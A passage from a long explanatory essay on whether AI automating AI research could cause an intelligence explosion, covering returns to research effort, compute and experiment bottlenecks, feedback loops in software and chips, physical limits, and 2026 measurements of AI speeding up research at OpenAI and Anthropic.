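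The exponent might also be low because experiments need chips, in which case removing people from the process would help much less. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure too. A researcher who uses AI to design better experiments may learn more from the same number. But newer models often use more tokens for the same task, so some of the 124-fold increase may not be additional work.

Naam also cites experiments with teams of AI agents. He finds that running more agents in parallel often solves problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. The clearest results for large teams suggest that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, or more slowly. He expects runaway self-improvement to require new conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that copies of current models would keep producing them.

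OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, seems to suggest the opposite. About 10,000 agents working in parallel found the solution in 88 hours. Naam replies that we know how many agents OpenAI ran, but not how much the additional ones contributed. Naam is right, and finding out would require giving the same problem to a much smaller team. Still, the result shows that a large team of agents can solve a very hard problem, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer.

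AI research also consists of many separate projects, and Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. A thousand agents may be little better than ten at finding one crucial idea, but with enough chips they could test a hundred times as many small improvements. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether progress in AI software comes mostly from many small improvements or a few major ideas.

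### Measuring returns over a short range

If returns to additional researchers are logarithmic, a loop can speed up at first and then slow down. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more papers than the last, as in the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's example, but each doubling of the workforce adds only one paper a month to its total output. The first six doublings of efficiency take 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.5 months, and the tenth takes 7.7 months, so someone who measured only the first two would conclude that progress was accelerating.

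The example illustrates Ord's warning that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will diverge. He treats returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as limited evidence against one. Near the threshold, tiny differences in returns can completely change the long-run result, and the available measurements of AI progress are noisy.

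The estimates of r for AI software have this problem because their ranges include values above and below 1. Even a precise estimate of 1.4 today would not determine how large an explosion would be. If r fell below 1 after three more doublings, progress would begin to slow when software was eight times as efficient as today, compared with about a million times after twenty doublings. Ord therefore recommends also looking at how the returns change as AI improves, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

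## Limits from computing power, experiments and physics

The returns ratio treats research effort as a single quantity. But research combines thinking with other inputs, such as experiments, and AI may not speed them all up equally. An AI researcher that writes code a thousand times faster than a person may still have to wait for the chips to run it.

### Why one slow step can set the pace

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for thinking and programming and 10 for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI makes them instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so it is only ten times faster. For the whole project to become a thousand times faster, the experiments would have to take less than two and a half hours.

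The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this reasoning to economic growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Farming and manufacturing have become much more productive, and their share of the economy has often fallen as a result, while many services have improved slowly and take up a growing share. Growth therefore comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains that the same can happen in research. Automating most of the steps that produce new ideas has a very different effect from automating all of them, because the remaining steps can prevent explosive growth.

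Economists call such steps weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. One reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts that weak links will limit growth after 2030 but expects few of them to involve human labour, with energy limits a more likely example. In the singularity argument, the explosion is supposed to start once AI can do a researcher's whole job. The inputs still scarce at that point are those that more thinking does not directly supply, such as chips, electricity, data and laboratory time.

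Software progress can also be limited by the parts that AI can't improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a system that relies on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half of the computing cost, making the improvable one free only doubles overall efficiency. They expect AI to be better at improving parts that are cheap to test, such as the code that runs a finished model, than at finding new model designs. Progress might then come in spurts. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

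### Computing power for experiments

Machine learning is largely an experimental science. Researchers often cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they test it, usually on a smaller model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. AI systems that do research need the same chips as these experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

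Economists often use the following function to describe how two inputs combine:

Y = (aC^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, C is computing power and L is research labour, including the work of AI researchers. The weight a sets the relative importance of computing power. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) × C. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, which has no ceiling.

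If C, L and Y all start at 1, C stays fixed and a is 0.5, more labour has these effects:

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Epoch AI used this function to argue that an explosion driven by software alone might not last long. A study of American manufacturing found that labour and capital replaced each other about as easily as a ρ of −0.4 implies. If the same were true of AI research, even unlimited AI labour would make progress less than six times as fast. Epoch AI concluded that the explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

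Tom Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the current pace. He doubts these figures apply to AI research, because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise to make better use of whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

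The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone on a company's research team were as good as its best member. The median guess was six times. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would speed up progress less than tenfold. They could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early.

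Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. With a thousand times the labour, the pace varies only about threefold across this range, but with a million times the labour it varies more than fortyfold. A shortage of chips might therefore slow the start of an explosion only a little but greatly limit its later stages. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more computing power for training in less than a year.

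His criticisms weaken the case for a low ρ but provide little direct evidence for a high one. He expects a high ceiling mainly because of his judgement about what could be done by superintelligent researchers, whom nobody has yet observed.

### Whether experiments have to be large

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, even if nobody builds another chip.

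A sceptic can answer that methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, so researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not let researchers run more such experiments, because developers use the same gains to train more capable models, and the experiments have to grow with those models.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tested both views with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how far the companies shifted from staff to chips as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They measured this shift by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). An elasticity above 1 means labour can make up for a lack of chips.

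Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, when they used raw computing power as the input. At that value, a limited supply of chips would not prevent an explosion. When they counted experiments as large as the leading training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. The estimates differ so much because each calculation became much cheaper over the decade, while each experiment at the largest scale became more expensive.

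The data cannot show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That figure came from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of the company's computing power went to experiments. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a large change over time could badly distort the estimate for large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams receive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

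Some historical evidence supports Davidson. Over the decade before 2025, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments could be run at that scale, yet algorithms kept improving. However, total computing power was also growing rapidly, and some discoveries are valuable only at large scale. GovAI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which helps large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. For reasons like these, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of the returns ratio for a fixed supply of chips.

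Chips are not necessarily the main constraint on today's AI agents that do research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent carried out eight research projects, first on older graphics chips and then on much faster ones. The faster chips brought no consistent improvement, and the agent's average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Its main weakness was designing experiments. The test was small and the agent was still poor at research, and a better one could make more use of the extra computing power. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), eleven conversations covered computing power as a limiting factor and five covered data. Some of the researchers saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem, and others saw it as a possible physical barrier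 to explosive growth.

### Three feedback loops

The supply of chips is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Because of this growth, a shortage of computing power would limit the pace of software progress without stopping it. In the production function with a negative ρ, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to C, so research effort grows as fast as computing power if AI labour is abundant. With a returns ratio of 1.4 and computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency would eventually grow about 3.6-fold a year, close to the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI has assumed for recent years. An explosion that reached this limit would speed up progress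 for a time, after which progress would return to roughly its old pace.

The pace could rise again if AI also sped up the supply of chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, with very rough estimates for each:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth before physical limits |
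|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and equipment makers | Many months to make enough new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research takes place entirely on computers, and AI companies have detailed records of their own work. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

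They consider the slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, the most likely to keep accelerating. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, so output keeps pace with inputs even without new ideas. If the robots also improve their own design, growth speeds up. Scarce raw materials slow growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

A slower explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop stalls. In one of their scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until AI designs better chips and builds more of them. In another, improvements in software and chip design together are too weak to sustain acceleration. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast, but only after robots take over building factories. Far superhuman AI would then arrive after a long industrial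 expansion, which would be much easier to notice than a change in a company's software.

They estimate a chance of about 90% that all three loops together would sustain acceleration. The estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war. It also assumes full automation of everything from mines to chip factories, which is far more demanding than automating AI research.

Electricity could limit this expansion well before the last loop starts. Davidson and colleagues think current chip technology could improve about a hundredfold. If better chips alone increased computing power 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that limit in five years. Further growth would then require a new kind of chip or more chips, and more chips need more electricity. Cunningham and colleagues also list capital and the size of the economy as possible constraints.

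### Experiments in the physical world

Outside AI research, experiments often involve cells, materials or patients, and more chips may not speed them up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automation could raise research output in every field by far more than the growing difficulty of research reduces it. But this applies only to the thinking. Automated researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, and how much computing power helps with that varies by field.

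*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because checking their results involves fewer bottlenecks. Other sciences could partly catch up if AI systems could order physical experiments as a service, much as biotechnology companies already hire outside firms to run studies. In the short term, human experts could use their knowledge of laboratory work to weed out weak proposals.

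AI's progress so far fits this pattern. Naam is sceptical of a runaway but expects superintelligence in narrow fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can generate unlimited problems and check the answers without waiting for physical experiments. GovAI notes that AI research has some of the same advantages, since AI agents can quickly test software changes and see which ones speed up their own work. Feedback in biology is often slower, noisier and more expensive.

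In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the complex-systems researcher Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on constant, detailed interaction with the outside world through the senses and action. On this view, a computer that redesigned itself in isolation could not become superintelligent. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technologies.

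Heylighen's argument is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion in a system cut off from the world, but AI companies are not trying to produce that. Their systems learn from human writing and from their own attempts at tasks, and they work with people and other software. The environment that matters most for AI research is also a data centre, which an AI doing the research can reach directly. The argument is more of a problem for the later claim that a system which excels at AI research will come to excel at everything else.

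Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish in their model between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI made only gradual progress in other kinds of work, for example because it lacked suitable training data. Such an explosion would fall short of the strong singularity claim unless the gains eventually spread.

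### How high the ceilings are

Ord lists several limits that could end an intelligence explosion. The lowest may be training data, which contain little information about skills that are hard to put into words or depend on local context. According to GovAI, internet text is also on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Training on problems with checkable answers avoids this shortage in some fields, but nobody knows how many.

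The algorithms could also reach a limit. Even an optimal neural network might use computing power far less efficiently than some entirely different kind of system, and an AI that was good only at refining neural networks might never find that system. Ord adds that growing size or complexity could strain a system and halt its progress before it reached any optimum.

Davidson and colleagues get their trillionfold estimate for software by comparing AI with the brain. They suppose that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations, while a person's learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching the brain would then make training 100,000 times as efficient. They guess, with very wide uncertainty, that a further ten-millionfold improvement is possible. No existing system, natural or artificial, shows that this second gain is achievable.

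Physics allows much better hardware than current technology does. Chips could become about a million times better if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. The energy available on Earth could support about 100,000 times today's chip production, and capturing all of the sun's output would allow another billionfold increase. Ord points out that the galaxy has about 200 billion stars, though expanding to others would be slow.

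Multiplied together, the three loops' limits allow a 10²³-fold increase in effective computing power on Earth. This measure combines hardware with software efficiency. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each thousandfold increase has recently produced an improvement about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software alone could produce up to four more such improvements, and all three loops together could produce up to seven or eight.

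These estimates make it unlikely that physics alone would stop AI near human level. They do not show how intelligent a system at the physical limit would be, because the relationship between computing power and capability might not hold that far. Some limits also depend on the task. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Even an ideal reasoner could lose a game from a bad enough starting position, would need experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end in perfect rationality, or that two explosions would end at the same level.

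## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The growth models depend on how much AI adds to research, which people outside the AI companies mostly had to guess until 2026. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their internal measurements, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic. Most of the evidence suggests that progress has sped up, but it doesn't establish by how much, or how much of the speedup came from AI.

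### OpenAI's pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. At each point in a document, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers measure this loss on text held out of the training data. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and some researchers use "perplexity" for both.

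In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of its models' loss on held-out code from its own codebase, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 later began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the newer model 47%.

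Those steps look small, but Pachocki argues that each one brought new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing before it answered. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

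METR's researchers then estimated how quickly the loss had fallen by fitting two straight lines to the figures for 13 models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

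### Explanations for the faster fall

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller version of this explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply a backlog of human ideas and use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. gw argues that any other explanation has to improve on this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

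The account relies partly on outsiders' guesses about OpenAI's training runs, but it fits both the timing and Pachocki's footnote. If the earlier trend was slow because pretraining had stalled, it is a poor baseline for the sevenfold figure. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, so the pace since February is closer to three times that average than seven times.

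The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the early progress. That could make the early curve too flat, but it could not produce a break in 2026. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

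A more basic difficulty is that loss leaves out much of what makes a finished model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and stressed that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models. The score in the last column is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that merges many benchmarks into one scale:

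| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, while GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third in ability. Loss can also change without a matching change in capability. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but two broad indexes of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to put the sevenfold figure into a growth equation as if capability had begun to rise seven times as fast.

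### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the most direct estimate of AI's contribution. From August to October, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

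The main measurement is the AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

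The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the company would move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, which means AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7. That is a large effect for a technology that wrote little of the companies' code a few years ago, but it is much smaller than the tenfold speed-up with which some simulations of an intelligence explosion begin.

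Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

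The redactions matter especially for the question of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a significant one that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted this analysis, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Critics also point out that METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, although it took no payment for the work. For now, readers have to decide how far to trust an estimate that rests on the word of people who saw the data.

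Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two parts, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the change, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers considered it plausible that models from as early as July had passed the company's early-warning threshold.

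### Writing code and doing research

The figures for individual tasks are much larger. The Decoder reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code, and the company's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. In a survey of 130 employees in March, the median respondent thought the model then in use had made them four times as productive. By the time of METR's assessment, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them around twelve times as productive.

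Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it cites METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In late 2025, Claude's code was also somewhat worse than that of Anthropic's engineers.

Even accurate figures for how much AI speeds up coding would be a poor guide to its effect on research as a whole, because slower steps, such as choosing questions and waiting for experiments, can limit the overall pace. If coding took half of a researcher's time, reducing that time to zero would at most double the researcher's output.

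Kwa pointed out that such a bottleneck also limits how much code people produce. If every project needed a fixed ratio of coding to other work, the amount of code could at most double too, so an eightfold increase means the ratio has changed. Abundant code may make up for some of the slower work, for example by letting researchers try ideas that would once have taken too much work to test. Much of the extra code may also be less valuable. One commenter on Kwa's post said that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

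By METR's figures, AI may make staff twelve times as productive but speed up progress only 1.7-fold. Each doubling of their productivity would then speed up progress by about 15%. Either the staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or progress depends mostly on something else, such as computing power for experiments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap in the length of tasks that AI can handle. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with a clear right answer, while work inside a company is messier. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizons implied. This does not contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, which applies to well-specified tasks, but rapid gains on such tasks could overstate how quickly AI is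 taking over the rest of the job.

### AI attempts at unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI at AI research have a score that a computer can check. For example, AI agents have outperformed experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. Some developers instead test their systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

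In August, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it could not look up the answers. One paper was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An author of each paper helped set the budget and later graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

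The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, additional credit for graphics chips, and full web access. It could ask copies of itself and several outside AI tools to review its drafts.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. Nine of the eleven who answered wrongly expected that they would.

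The agents' weakness was judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

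Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, since an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. But neither paper came close to acceptance, and the same mistakes appeared in two trial runs and in a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 had a particular weakness, but weaker evidence of how often it would matter. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

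They also point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a fixed measure. Their result may be compatible with METR's, because AI could double the pace at Anthropic by speeding up well-defined work while people still choose the directions. McCandlish described METR's view in similar terms, saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

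### What researchers and forecasters expect

In August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities about automated AI research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves.

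The group was small and not randomly selected, so the proportions cannot be generalized to the whole field. The split between companies and universities is also hard to interpret, because company researchers see unreleased systems but may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. The expectation of secrecy has held up fairly well, since METR's estimate of 1.9 depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that a previous estimate without the newest of these models was about 1.7.

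In 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI research would run without human involvement by the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's next update barely changed its forecasts.

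In November, after METR's report, the group sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's unanimous view is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI able to replace the best researchers arriving in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

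The new forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of 2, so they cannot independently confirm that estimate. Someone who thinks the true factor is closer to 1.3 has good reason to expect later dates. A forecaster who accepts the estimate still has to decide whether the pace will keep rising.

### Telling a one-off speed-up from a loop

AI progress has accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration on several measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, increased reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model came from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat.

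A one-off gain raises the pace once, while a self-sustaining loop keeps raising it. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in the year to October 2026. The table shows how much more it would make in two simple cases. In the first, the pace stays at twice the old one. In the second, it doubles immediately and then again after every two years' worth of progress:

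| Months after October 2026 | Steady pace | Compounding pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 year's worth | 2 years' worth |
| 9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 1.75 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | no limit |

The last column resembles the reasoning behind Cotra's warning that, if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The column ignores any minimum time a round of improvement might take. Repeating METR's assessment in mid-2027 should help to distinguish a one-off gain from a compounding loop, because the two diverge quickly. A pace still near twice the old one would suggest a one-off gain, and a pace of four times or more would suggest a loop.

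A rising pace would not by itself show a software loop, because a company might just be buying more chips. Developers could address this by publishing how much computing power they need to reach a fixed level of capability. In a software loop, that requirement should fall faster with each generation, even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before. If gw's account of OpenAI is right, the requirement should fall quickly while the company works through its backlog of ideas, then fall at roughly its former rate.

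A loop also requires each new model to be more useful to researchers than the last. The self-reports fit this, since Anthropic's staff doubled their estimates of their productivity within a few months of switching to newer internal models. A company could test this properly by randomly assigning research teams either the newest model or the previous one, then comparing their results on the same amount of computing power. If teams with the newer model consistently produced more code but no more discoveries, the loop would be weak. Shadow evaluations of successive models would show whether AI was also learning to choose research directions, the part of the job that still makes the pace of research depend on the number of people.

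Pretraining loss is less suitable for this purpose because it cannot fall below a floor set by the unpredictable part of the text, and nobody knows where that floor is. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only about 17% if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor even as each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence, so the loss curve could flatten during an intelligence explosion.

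## A sudden jump or a continuous acceleration

AI research could speed up visibly, with each year faster than the last, or one system could leap ahead before anyone outside its developer noticed. People often call the second case a discontinuity, but the word has three senses. A mathematician may mean a divergence to infinity, as in singular growth, while a forecaster usually means a jump far above an established trend, and a historian may mean a turning point after which life is different in kind, however long the change took.

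A turning point needs neither a divergence nor a jump. Suppose world economic growth rose smoothly from 3% a year to 30% over a decade and stayed there. Output would then grow about 2,600-fold over the next thirty years, without a sudden change in any single year or a climb towards infinity. The printing press is a real example. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years after it. The pace clearly changed, but no jump stands out from the noisy record.

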